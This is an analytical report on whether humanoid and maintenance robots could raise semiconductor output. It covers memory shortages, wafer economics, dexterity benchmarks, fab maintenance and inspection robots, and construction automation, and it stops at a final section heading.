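Robot makers are already short of memory, although they use very little. Mehrotra said in August that demand for memory chips was 50% higher than supply. Micron expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to TechRadar's *'Robots could need 200GB+ of DRAM'*, and SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030.

The main cause is AI data centers, which have begun using the same low-power memory as phones and robots. 박 (2026) reports in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* that memory makers give priority to server products because they are more profitable. SK Hynix now mass-produces a 192 GB module for Nvidia's servers, which holds as much memory as two AI5 robot computers. Robot and car makers are asking for long-term supply contracts, which used to go mostly to cloud companies.

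In July, Nvidia raised the prices of its robot computers by 33% to 101%. It gave no reason, but Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reports that industry observers suspect memory costs. The increases for the two Thor modules support this, since the 64 GB module went up by $1,000 and the 128 GB module by $2,000, about $16 per gigabyte in both cases. The larger module now costs $4,999, a sixth of what Binder assumes for a whole robot body.

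Nvidia plans to release Thor modules with 16 and 32 GB of memory in early 2027, according to ServeTheHome. They use the same processor design with some parts disabled, so they need less memory but not necessarily fewer wafers. Nvidia is also retiring some older robot modules early because it can't get memory for them, Tom's Hardware reports. Small developers whose software depends on Nvidia's programming tools have few alternatives, as one noted in the robotics forum thread *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*.

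Tesla has cut the memory in its AI chips. On October 1, Elon Musk announced that the AI5 would have 72 GB instead of 144 GB, and that its successor, the AI6, would have 144 GB instead of 216 GB. He wanted to cut costs and secure enough memory for Optimus production. A day later he raised the AI5 to 96 GB because Tesla would otherwise have been the only customer for the smallest version of that memory, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026). The same memory supply will now equip 1.5 times as many robots as it would have at 144 GB per chip. Musk expects a negligible effect on performance because the bandwidth is unchanged, but Tesla has yet to show this in a production robot.

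The shortage also affects accelerators. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia's AI servers would cost over 15% more from early 2027, depending on how much memory they contain.

### Tesla's plan for its own fab

In January, Musk told investors that Tesla would have to build a "TeraFab" to avoid a probable chip shortage in three or four years, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026). The TeraFab would make processors and memory and package them on one site. The project now includes SpaceX and will also make chips for AI satellites. According to Electrek, Musk claims that all existing fabs together produce about 2% of what these projects will need, and he expects millions of Optimus robots to help build and run the TeraFab.

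The first investment in Terafab is $16.8 billion, according to *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026). By October the project had a licence for Intel's 14A process and had reportedly begun ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, according to *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). TSMC was discussing whether to help build and maintain the plant in return for some of its capacity. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips and $119 billion as the cost of a possible expansion.

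Metavert puts the planned output at 100,000 wafers a month, nearly eight times what ten million robots with Thor-sized processors would need. Demand from robots alone can't justify a plant of that size, so most of its chips would have to go to satellites, cars or data centers.

Terafab would let Musk's companies decide who gets its chips, but it would depend on the same equipment makers as other chipmakers. If each wafer needs 25 EUV exposures and a machine averages 100,000 exposures a month, the full plant would need 25 EUV machines, more than a third of ASML's expected 2026 shipments.

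Samsung, which already makes processors and memory, set up a unit in July to develop and sell humanoids, according to 권 (2026), *로봇용 D램 수요 4년 새 20배…삼성·SK, 새 시장 공략*.

### Choosing between a robot and an accelerator

When wafers are scarce, a chip company tends to make whatever earns most per wafer. At $4,999 each, the 64 Thor modules from one wafer bring in about $320,000. The 45 accelerators from a similar wafer bring in about $1.5 million at Binder's server price. Robot makers would have to pay roughly $24,000 per module to match that, before allowing for differences in the cost of memory and other parts.

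Whether they would pay that much depends on what a robot can earn. These are the yearly earnings from one wafer's worth of processors, using Binder's figures for wages and for today's accelerator rents:

| Use of one wafer | Yearly earnings |
|---|---|
| 45 accelerators rented out at $2.50 an hour | $0.8 million |
| 64 robots with on-board computers | $17 million |
| 45 accelerators running 169 robots | $44 million |
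| 45 accelerators doing the office work of 730 people | $51 million |

Only the first row describes the present. To match it, a robot with an on-board computer would have to earn about $12,000 a year after the cost of its body and electricity. If the body lasts five years, the robot would have to earn about $2.20 for every hour of the year before those costs. A robot that can do a person's job could easily earn that much, but most current humanoids can't do one, so in 2026 buyers have good reason to prefer accelerators.

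The other rows assume AI that can replace any worker. Office work would then be slightly more valuable than robot work and would need no robot bodies, so the first wafers would probably go to accelerators for office work. As more AI systems did that work, its price would fall, and buyers would shift more of their chips to robots until an extra wafer earned the same in either use. Where connections were reliable, buyers would run robots from data centers, which get more work from each wafer.

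### When robots repay their chips

Robots that help build fabs could add many times more chips to total output than they use. If 6,000 robots replaced the whole construction crew of one fab, their processors would take 94 wafers to make. A fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month produces that many in under three hours. If the robots got the fab running a month earlier, it would make about 25,000 extra wafers, more than 250 times what the robots used.

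If the construction robots don't make the fab open earlier, they add no chip output to offset the chips they use. That would happen if enough human builders were available anyway, or if the finished building had to wait for EUV machines. A robot that frees a worker in a warehouse adds chip capacity only indirectly, if at all.

Robots that build a fab also need their chips at the start of construction, years before the first extra wafers emerge. Maintenance robots could make up for the chips they use sooner. Equipping 500 of them would take about 8 wafers, and if they raised the output of a fab making 25,000 wafers a month by 0.1%, it would make 300 more wafers a year. The first of these would be finished after about three months.

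Chipmakers could therefore equip the first robots in their own supply chain without much effect on AI data centers. Replacing every worker building 80 fabs at once would take 480,000 robots, whose chips would use 7,500 wafers, about 1% of what accelerators use. Heavy demand would come later, from the millions of robots working elsewhere. A company that makes both chips and robots has the strongest reason to supply its own fabs first, since it keeps the extra chips. Other robot owners would sell to whoever paid most, so chipmakers would have to outbid other buyers.

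## Tests of robot dexterity and reliability

Maintenance robots can raise a fab's output only if they can do the manual work its technicians do. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed what robots could do without a person controlling them. Three of the 14 tasks it covered involve getting around, and robots already do all three outside the lab, at least in limited areas. The other 11 involve handling objects, such as connecting cables inside a computer, assembling flat-pack furniture and folding laundry. Of those 11, only picking up varied items in warehouses was in established commercial use. Handling objects requires more precision than getting around, since a 10 cm error that is harmless when a robot crosses a room would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

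### Results up to early 2026

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting four types of rigid connector | 100% | Slow, at 27 seconds each |
| Folding 850 napkins in 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | 60% |
| Picking varied items in warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (CATL) | 99% | About the same |
| Sorting packages for an hour (Figure) | 95% | A quarter |
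| Threading shoelaces through eyelets (ByteDance) | 83% | A fifth |
| Folding jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | A tenth or less |
| Varied challenges, including turning a key (Physical Intelligence) | 52% | A fifth for the key |

Many of these figures come from the robots' makers, and the warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists. The high success rates are for jobs that hardly change from one repetition to the next.

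Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to wider use to be weak transfer, the inability to carry a skill over to new objects and places. Physical Intelligence's robot, for example, turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Weak transfer matters less in a fab than in a home. A fab is tidy and well lit, and a chipmaker may own dozens of identical etching machines, so a robot could practice on an exact copy of the machine it will service. Weak transfer matters more for breakdowns, which differ each time, and for small suppliers with unusual equipment.

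Epoch found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though they can partly make up for this by working longer. A robot that works 20 hours a day works 140 hours a week, 3.5 times a normal working week, so it matches one employee if it is 3.5 times slower. If it is ten times slower, replacing one employee takes about three robots. Binder's assumption that one robot does the work of four employees therefore requires robots that work at human speed. At the speeds Epoch found, building 80 fabs at once would take 410,000 to 1.4 million robots instead of 120,000.

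### Faster progress since the summer

In July, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) published *RoboDojo*, a harder test run without any company's involvement. They trained ten robot-control models on 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, then gave each model ten tries at every task on real two-armed robots. The best model completed the task in 23 of its 180 tries, or 12.8%. No model plugged in a charger in 100 combined tries, and only two inserted a set of tubes, once each.

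General-purpose language models, which control a robot by writing code for it, have since overtaken the models built for robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF that gives a two-armed robot 30 tries at each of 16 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 41.2% of tries, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model to tie a knot and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 tries at the T-shirt.

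Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. On this index, the best model's odds of beating a model from 2024 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. Its odds on precision tasks showed no measurable improvement in the year to August, then rose 21-fold in three months. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. These figures seem to include failed tries, so a single try would take about three minutes and cost $12. After another year at the recent pace, the best language model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

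Results still depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a test based on real jobs such as making coffee, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

Robots have also become better at transferring skills to new settings. In September the humanoid maker Figure reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen, where they folded towels, made beds and tidied living rooms. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that learned to fold clothes on small, cheap arms and then did so on large industrial ones, without any folding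 demonstrations on them. If that works for maintenance, a chipmaker could switch to new robots without training them from scratch.

### One maintenance job, step by step

Plasma etching leaves deposits on the walls of the etching chamber, which can flake off onto wafers. To clean the chamber, technicians periodically stop the machine, flush out its toxic gases, let it cool and open it. This is one of the most common kinds of preventive maintenance. The figures in this table are rough estimates, because the values vary between machines, and manufacturers seldom publish them.

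| Step | Force | Precision | Touch | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the chamber, lift out worn parts | 50–200 newtons for parts of 5–20 kg | 1 mm | Noticing that a part has tilted or stuck | Scraping metal sheds particles |
| Undo and tighten bolts | 2–20 newton-meters of torque | 0.5 mm to start a thread | Noticing a crossed thread | Clean tools, no stray grease |
| Replace rubber seals | A few newtons | 0.1–0.5 mm | Noticing a twist in the seal | A hair or scratch can cause a leak |
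| Connect gas, water and power lines | Up to 50 newtons; for many gas fittings, finger-tight plus an eighth of a turn | Under 1 mm | Telling a tight fitting from a jammed one | No dust inside gas lines |
| Wipe down the walls | 5–30 newtons | 1 cm, without missing a spot | Keeping the pressure even | Particles well under a micrometer can ruin chips |
| Check for leaks | Under 5 newtons | 1 cm | Very little | A clean probe |

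Apart from trials of purpose-built robots in fabs, the closest published results come from other kinds of work. Lifting is the smallest difficulty. Boston Dynamics' Stretch already unloads heavy boxes in warehouses, apparently faster than people do, and industrial arms can place heavy parts very accurately. But a robot lifting a brittle quartz ring out of a chamber would also have to notice if the ring jammed, and unloading boxes doesn't test that.

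Factory machines have long driven screws that are always in the same place. Choosing the right tool and finding each bolt is harder. In the closest furniture-assembly demonstration that Epoch AI found, a robot held the planks and a person did all the screwing. The best comparisons for the seals are other flexible objects, such as the shoelaces (83%) and XDOF's knot. In both cases a robot can see a mistake and try again, whereas a slightly twisted seal looks much like a good one.

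Robots have had their best results at connecting lines. CATL claims that its robots plug in connectors on flexible cables, which twist and sag, with 99% success at human speed. But those connectors are easy to reach, and no robot had attempted the cramped inside of a computer case, which is more like the back of an etching machine. The robots that failed to plug in a charger used general-purpose models with only 100 demonstrations of the task. Companies can evidently get much better results by working on a single connection for a long time, and a fab with many identical machines might justify that effort.

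Existing tests are least informative about cleaning in fabs. Robots can wipe counters and scrub a greasy pan, but judges look only for visible dirt. A chamber can look spotless and still shed particles that ruin chips. The leak check is probably the easiest step to automate, since pumps and instruments do most of it. A robot may only have to move a probe around the joints while a detector checks for helium.

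### Are hands or brains the tighter limit?

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoids lack the sense of touch that human dexterity depends on and the data to learn dexterity. Brooks has built robots for decades and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them in a form that people could understand. Nobody can yet do this for touch, so companies train robots on videos, which don't record it.

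Brooks illustrates the point with an experiment from a Swedish laboratory. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took four times as long. This shows how much touch helps, but she still succeeded, and a robot four times slower than a person can be useful. However, she could still feel forces through the rest of her hand and arm. In a fab, the fumbling would be a bigger problem than the lost time, because a part dropped in a chamber can damage the chamber.

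In a conversation with Lee, Cotra leans toward thinking that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. The best evidence for this comes from Chen and colleagues, who also had people operate the test robots by remote control. The people completed every task, while the best model managed 12.8% with the same arms, so control rather than hardware limited the models on these tasks. The models also made mistakes that better hands wouldn't fix. In simulation, many failed to line up a key but went through the motion of inserting it anyway.

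XDOF's results suggest the same, since success doubled in two months with a new model. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an earlier simulated test in which a language model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the testers told it to use the handles. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that after five rounds of practice, GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint a surprisingly good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

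These results don't show whether robots can work on chip equipment, because Chen and colleagues chose tasks that their robots could physically do, and none was as delicate as fitting a vacuum seal. Better models are also still slow to react. When the AI company Anthropic tested language models on direct control of simulated robots, it paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move, because many would otherwise have failed simply for being too slow. A person tightens their grip about a tenth of a second after an object starts to slip. To react that quickly, a robot needs a faster, simpler controller than a language model, and the controller needs a way to detect the slip.

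Figure's result shows that data on human behaviour can help a great deal even if it contains little information about touch. But towels and bedding don't require precise handling. Brooks quotes a colleague who guesses that robots trained by demonstration are precise to within 1 to 3 cm, and points out that this is enough to fold a towel. Starting a bolt in its thread takes roughly 20 to 60 times that precision. Industrial arms can easily position a tool that accurately, so the difficulty is in seeing or feeling where the bolt should go.

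Binder thinks simple grippers will be able to do a lot if an intelligent system controls them. His examples are amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, and the remote manipulators that workers have used to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. In both cases a human was in control and could feel some force through the hook's cable or the manipulator's mechanical linkage. The examples are therefore good evidence that a robot can do without fingers, but weaker evidence that it can do without touch. Surgical robots are better evidence about touch, because for most of their history the common ones gave surgeons no sense of force, and surgeons learned to judge it by eye. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentioned the argument that infrared sensors could supplement crude touch sensors, much as lidar supplements the cameras in self-driving cars.

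Binder also expects people to redesign work for machines, for example by mounting a tool directly on a robot's arm instead of having a robot hand hold it. Warehouse robots already do best where companies arranged the building around them. An equipment maker could replace a dozen bolts with one clamp, or give all the gas lines a single connector that fits only one way. Small changes, such as adding alignment marks, could come quickly. But changing the inside of a chamber can affect the chips, so a chipmaker would have to test the process again. The machines it already owns were also built for human hands.

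Chipmakers could cheaply test much of what is in dispute by having experienced technicians clean a chamber using robot arms that give them no touch feedback. If the technicians succeeded, better AI might be all that robots lacked. If they kept ruining seals, Brooks would have a strong case. Cotra would also want to know whether nobody is able to build a great robot hand or whether building one just isn't worth the money yet.

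### Small errors in a long job

Cleaning a chamber can easily take 100 separate steps. As with chip yield, small error rates add up. At 99% success per step, the chance of finishing without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. A robot with the 99% success rate that CATL claims for connectors would therefore fail at most jobs of this length. Technicians make mistakes too, but they usually notice and correct them. If a robot corrects a share r of its errors and its success rate per step is p, the chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected error is

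(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))¹⁰⁰

| Success rate per step | Job succeeds, no errors corrected | Job succeeds, 90% of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.9% |

A robot that corrects nine in ten of its errors leaves as few uncorrected as one that makes a tenth as many and corrects none. Most tests measure only whether a robot finishes a task from a standard starting position. Some models score nearly 100% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, but *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) argues that these scores are a poor measure of how well they recover from a bad grasp or a collision. Its more than 2,000 scenarios start from real failures, and the hardest require a robot to put its surroundings back in order before continuing.

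Checking the work more often also helps. Suppose a robot does each step of a 100-step task correctly 99% of the time, and its tests detect any error. If it tests only at the end and starts again after a failure, it will need 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If it tests after every ten steps and repeats only those ten after a failure, it will need about 111 steps. Some mistakes don't allow a second attempt, such as scratching the surface that a seal presses against, and real tests miss others. A leak test won't reveal particles, and test wafers won't reveal every defect.

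The error rate also determines how many people a fab would still need. Suppose each of the 1,200 machines in a cleanroom needs a 100-step job every two weeks, which makes 600 jobs a week, and robots call a person whenever they can't correct a mistake. If 37% of jobs succeeded, the robots would call about 380 times a week, and the fab would need a large maintenance crew. At 90% they would call about 60 times, and at 99% only six. Amazon's warehouse robot already works this way, requesting help with the few items it can't handle. One person following instructions from an AI might be able to handle six calls a week, but the fab would still need that person nearby.

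### Wear and repair

Lee regards frequent breakdowns as a separate obstacle from dexterity. A prototype may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Nobody will want to use even an error-free robot if a motor in its elbow wears out every week and it has to go back to the factory. Lee expects companies to prefer simpler, sturdier machines that do 90% of a task, with a person to do the rest.

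There is little published evidence on robot durability. Salvador reports that Figure's robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours over ten months of 2025, or about one part every 50 seconds. A robot working around the clock would reach 1,250 hours in 52 days, so the trial was too short to show whether a humanoid could keep that up for years. DYNA's napkin-folding robot ran for 24 hours without help, which is impressive for a demonstration but less than a factory would need.

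Capable robots could be profitable even with a short life, since by Binder's figures they earn back their price in about six weeks. A short life would matter more while parts are scarce, because the number of robots in use can't exceed yearly production multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If reducer makers can supply enough parts for 500,000 robots a year, the world could keep 2.5 million working if they last five years, but only 500,000 if they last one. Reusing reducers from broken robots would help, unless the reducers were what wore out.

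Repairs also take labour. If 480,000 construction robots each broke down once a week and each repair took four hours, the repairs would need 48,000 full-time workers. With one breakdown per 1,000 hours of work, they would need about 8,000. If robots could do the repairs at human speed, around the clock, even weekly breakdowns would occupy 2.4% of the robots. Replacing a worn joint means undoing and refastening bolts and connectors, so a robot that could service an etching chamber could probably do it, especially if the joint came off as a single unit.

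Fingers are likely to be a robot's weakest part. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and Tesla has had trouble with hands that break easily. Industrial arms with simple grippers often last ten years or more. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. For fab maintenance, the sturdiest choice may be a wheeled arm that changes tools as it works and plugs into the wall.

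## Robots at work in chip factories and on building sites

Lam Research, a leading maker of etching machines, already sells a wheeled robotic arm called Dextro that helps technicians maintain them. It works in factories where people rarely touch the wafers any more. For decades chipmakers have focused on automating wafer handling and processing, and have left most of the work on the machines to people.

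### What people still do in a fab

In a modern fab, wafers travel in sealed boxes of up to 25. Vehicles on ceiling tracks carry each box to a machine and lower it onto a loading port, and a robot inside the machine takes out the wafers. Software routes each box, sends the machine its settings and corrects those settings when measurements of earlier wafers drift. Older fabs have less of this equipment. People still carry the boxes at some of them, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026).

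Most of the remaining work is on the machines and the building. *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이호길, 2026) lists equipment maintenance, parts supply and facility management as jobs that still need people. Technicians also diagnose breakdowns, and process engineers work on yield. AI could do much of the process engineers' work without a robot. Construction crews and the equipment makers' field engineers install new machines, and neither group is included in a chipmaker's headcount.

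TSMC planned for about 6,000 employees at its first three fabs in Arizona, or 2,000 each. In Kumamoto, Japan, its joint venture planned for 3,400 people at two fabs with a combined output of 100,000 wafers a month, or 34 people per 1,000 monthly wafers. If an Arizona fab makes 25,000 wafers a month, it will have 80 people per 1,000 monthly wafers. The difference is probably due in part to the Arizona fabs' newer processes, which have more steps.

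At $150,000 each, those 2,000 people would cost $300 million a year. If a leading-edge wafer sells for roughly $20,000, the fab's annual sales would be $6 billion, and payroll would be about 5% of that. A chipmaker would gain about as much from 5% more output as from replacing all the staff with free robots, provided the extra wafers cost little to make. So maintenance robots are worth more for keeping machines running than for saving wages.

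Replacing the technicians would not take many robots either. The fab never closes, so if 800 of its 2,000 employees are technicians who each work 40 hours a week, about 190 of them are there at any moment. About 190 robots could replace them if the robots worked at human speed. At the speeds Epoch AI found in early 2026, the fab would need between 570 and 1,900.

### Robots that inspect

Companies have published far more about robots that look at equipment than about robots that touch it.

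| Robot | Work | Stage in December 2026 | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot at GlobalFoundries | Inspection | In use | Number of inspections, mission success rate |
| Dextro from Lam Research | Maintenance of etching machines | On sale and in use | Claims about accuracy and output, but no failure rate |
| Atlas at GlobalFoundries | Handling tasks, not yet chosen | Tests start in early 2027 | None |
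| Robots for Samsung's fabs | Maintenance, probably first | Choosing partners, with use planned from 2028 | None |

Spot is a four-legged robot from Hyundai's Boston Dynamics. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that does not make leading-edge chips, has used it in Burlington, Vermont, for more than four years. The company had considered installing thousands of fixed sensors instead, according to Boston Dynamics' *Automating Predictive Maintenance at semiconductor manufacturer GlobalFoundries*, but its deputy director of factory automation, Samantha Garrison, said that putting sensors on every piece of equipment would not be economical. Burlington is an older plant that processes 200-millimeter wafers. Builders of a new fab could install many of those sensors along with the pumps, so they would have less use for a robot that walks around reading gauges.

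Spot walks among pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment, reading gauges and measuring temperatures (최란, 2026, *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스*). In Singapore it also reports possible faults with recommended fixes (Subhani, 2026, *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries’ quest to equip humanoid robots*). Two Spots began work in the sub-fab there in April 2026. By November they had walked nearly 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections with a 99% success rate, according to a company announcement covered in Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026).

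That averages roughly 390 inspections and 4 km a day for the pair over about 230 days. If a person needed a minute for each inspection, the robots would be doing about 45 hours of work a week, slightly more than one full-time job. The success rate applies to missions, which probably means the robots nearly always finished their rounds. It does not measure how many failing pumps they caught, how many false alarms they raised or how much downtime GlobalFoundries avoided.

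GlobalFoundries' decision to buy more Spot robots is better evidence that they are useful. The company is extending their use to its sites in Malta, New York, and Dresden, Germany. It also plans to more than double the number of inspections by using Spot's cameras for visual checks, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). When Spot finds an overheating pump, a technician still has to replace the pump.

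### Robots that do maintenance

Dextro, a robot Lam Research introduced in December 2024, does some of the manual steps in cleaning the chambers of one family of etching machines. A technician wheels it to the machine, where it can fit replaceable parts, tighten bolts on vacuum seals and clean deposits off the chamber wall. Notebookcheck's *Lam Research's Dextro robot brings 2x precision to semiconductor maintenance* repeats Lam's claim that Dextro is twice as precise as manual work.

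The arm is a standard industrial model, the UR5e, with a reach of 850 mm and a payload of 5 kg, according to The Robot Report. That makes it too weak to lift many of the 5 to 20 kg parts that technicians remove from a chamber. It positions its tool to within about 0.03 mm, but Lam says these maintenance tasks need sub-micron precision, so special tools or guides presumably do the final alignment. This fits Binder's expectation that people will redesign work to suit simple grippers, and it suggests that a maintenance robot may not need humanlike hands for a job its designers know in advance.

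Lam says the gains come from getting a machine back into production at the first attempt. A Samsung manager, quoted in the launch announcement, credited Dextro's "error-free maintenance" with making production more consistent. Lam chose both the customer and the quotation, and it has not published how often the robot fails or needs help. On an investor call transcribed in Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said that customers were adopting Dextro rapidly and that the number of maintenance tasks it could automate had doubled since the start of 2026. But he also said the introduction of Lam's automated services was in its "very early stages".

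Building enough Dextros would be easy. According to Notebookcheck, each can look after 50 to 100 chambers that need monthly maintenance, which means two or three jobs a day. Lam has more than 100,000 chambers worldwide, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Covering them all would take 1,000 to 2,000 robots, under half a percent of the robotic arms made in 2025. The slow part is teaching the robot each task on each type of machine and persuading chipmakers to trust the result.

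Samsung wants robots for the same kind of work. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that the company had set up a team to put robots in its fabs, probably starting with preventive maintenance. 이호길, citing industry sources, reports that Samsung plans to choose robot makers as partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using the robots in 2028. Samsung already knows Dextro well, so the new team suggests that the company wants to automate much more than Dextro can do.

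GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, in early 2027. Atlas can lift about 50 kg, so it could handle parts that are too heavy for Dextro. The tests are at an earlier stage than Samsung's plan, because they are meant to find tasks a humanoid could do, work out what it would need and begin training it. Boston Dynamics (2026) says it had promised all its 2026 Atlas robots to Hyundai and Google DeepMind, so chipmakers could not have begun testing Atlas sooner. The companies call GlobalFoundries the first chipmaker to test humanoids.

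Chipmakers also want robots from different suppliers to share equipment. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly working together on charging standards for mobile robots (Chen 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). EconoTimes reports that the proposals cover batteries, connectors, charging stations and communications, but that the talks are between working-level staff and have produced no approved specification or schedule. The three companies compete fiercely, so their cooperation suggests that they expect to own many such robots, though it doesn't show how soon.

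### How much output maintenance robots could add

Suppose that monthly maintenance takes a chamber out of production for 24 of the month's 720 hours, and that technicians have to repeat one job in ten. A robot that never had to repeat a job would save 2.4 hours a month and raise the chamber's output by about 0.3%. If it also halved the time per job, the total gain would be about 2%. Eliminating maintenance downtime entirely would raise output by less than 4%.

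Leading-edge output grows by about 14% a year, so even that perfect robot would add only a one-time gain equal to about three months of ordinary growth. The fab's total output would rise by less if other machines were the bottleneck. Better maintenance might also prevent breakdowns, which would raise the maximum gain somewhat. But replacing technicians adds no machines, so the industry would still need more fabs to double output. The fab engineer also doubts that technicians limit chip output.

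### The people who build a fab

Lam's executives told investors in January 2026 that a shortage of cleanroom space was holding back spending on chip equipment. In the middle of the year, Archer said customers were timing equipment orders to fill new cleanrooms as they opened. This suggests that a lack of space was limiting equipment purchases by at least some chipmakers. The limit was not rigid, since Lam raised its forecast of the industry's 2026 equipment spending over the same months from about $135 billion to just over $150 billion. The shortage also reflects how many fabs chipmakers chose to start a few years earlier, not only how long each took to build.

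In 2023 TSMC said about 12,000 people a day were working on its Arizona site, where it was building two fabs. That is about 6,000 per fab, the same as Intel's figure for a typical project. Excavator operators, concrete workers and ironworkers are the largest groups at the start of construction. Electricians, pipefitters and sheet-metal workers are the largest groups later, when crews fit out the cleanroom and the levels that support it, and then connect the machines.

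Construction robots would be valuable mainly because they could finish fabs sooner. If a project averages half its peak workforce over three years, it takes about 18 million hours of work. At $60 an hour, labour costs $1.1 billion, roughly a tenth of Intel's typical $10 billion fab. A fab that sells 25,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each brings in that much in a little over two months. Opening a few months early could therefore be worth more than eliminating all construction wages.

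### What robots do on building sites

Construction robots mostly do one repetitive task, with a person nearby to set them up.

| Work | Robots and automatic machines in use | Published productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Earthmoving | Self-driving trucks in mines, supervised excavators on a few building sites | About 700 extra working hours a year per mining truck |
| Reinforcing concrete | Gantry robots that tie steel bars together | Up to 1,100 ties an hour, according to the maker |
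| Layout | Wheeled printers that draw the plans on the floor | Up to ten times manual speed, according to one maker |
| Drilling | Robots that drill ceiling holes from a digital plan | Little independent data |
| Pipe welding | Automatic welding heads, robot arms in workshops | Three to five times manual output, according to one maker |
| Connecting chipmaking equipment | Mainly automatic welding heads | Little independent data |

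The makers' claims assume good conditions. HP gives the tenfold figure for its layout printer as a maximum, and an obstructed floor would slow the robot down. Cynthia Brosque and Martin Fischer of Stanford University compared ten construction robots with ordinary methods in 2022. The robots shortened their tasks by a factor of 2.3 on average, but a few very fast robots raised that average, and the median was only 1.4.

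Speeding up one task also helps only in proportion to the labour it takes. If a task takes a share f of all the work on a project and a robot does it s times as fast, the total falls to

1 − f + f/s

If layout is 2% of a project's labour, a robot that does it ten times as fast saves 1.8% of the total. If pipework is 30%, a robot that is 1.4 times as fast saves 8.6%. Saved labour shortens the schedule only when the rest of the project is waiting for that task, and fab builders often have other work to do meanwhile.

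Earthmoving has the best long-term record, though it comes from mining. Rio Tinto began trials of self-driving trucks in Australia in 2008. It estimated that in 2017 each one worked about 700 hours more than an ordinary truck, at around 15% lower cost. If an ordinary truck works 6,000 hours a year, the extra hours are a 12% gain. After nearly ten years, about a fifth of the company's trucks in the region were self-driving. Mines suit self-driving trucks unusually well because the trucks follow the same private roads for years.

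Building sites change every day, and autonomous excavators have to plan where to dig as well as where to drive. In 2025 the American company Bedrock Robotics used supervised autonomous excavators to move about 50,000 cubic meters of earth at the site of a new factory, loading it into trucks driven by people. The job was large, but it does not show how the machines compare with skilled operators on cost or speed.

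Drilling and welding robots usually need people to do the preparation. Hilti's Jaibot finds its position on the building plan and drills the ceiling holes from which pipes and cable trays will hang, but a worker moves it around the site. Fabs have long joined gas pipes by orbital welding, in which a small head clamps around two tubes and carries an electrode around the joint. The welding is automatic, but a pipefitter still has to cut the tubes, align them, fill them with argon to keep out air, and attach the head.

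Contractors can avoid some of these difficulties by moving work off site. They already assemble racks of pipes and sections of cleanroom in workshops and deliver them nearly complete. Robots do better in workshops because the parts arrive in the same position each time. Novarc, a Canadian company, claims the three- to fivefold gain in the table for robots that weld pipe in workshops. If fab builders standardized their designs and ordered the same modules for many fabs, ordinary factory robots could do much of the work off site.

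### Connecting the machines

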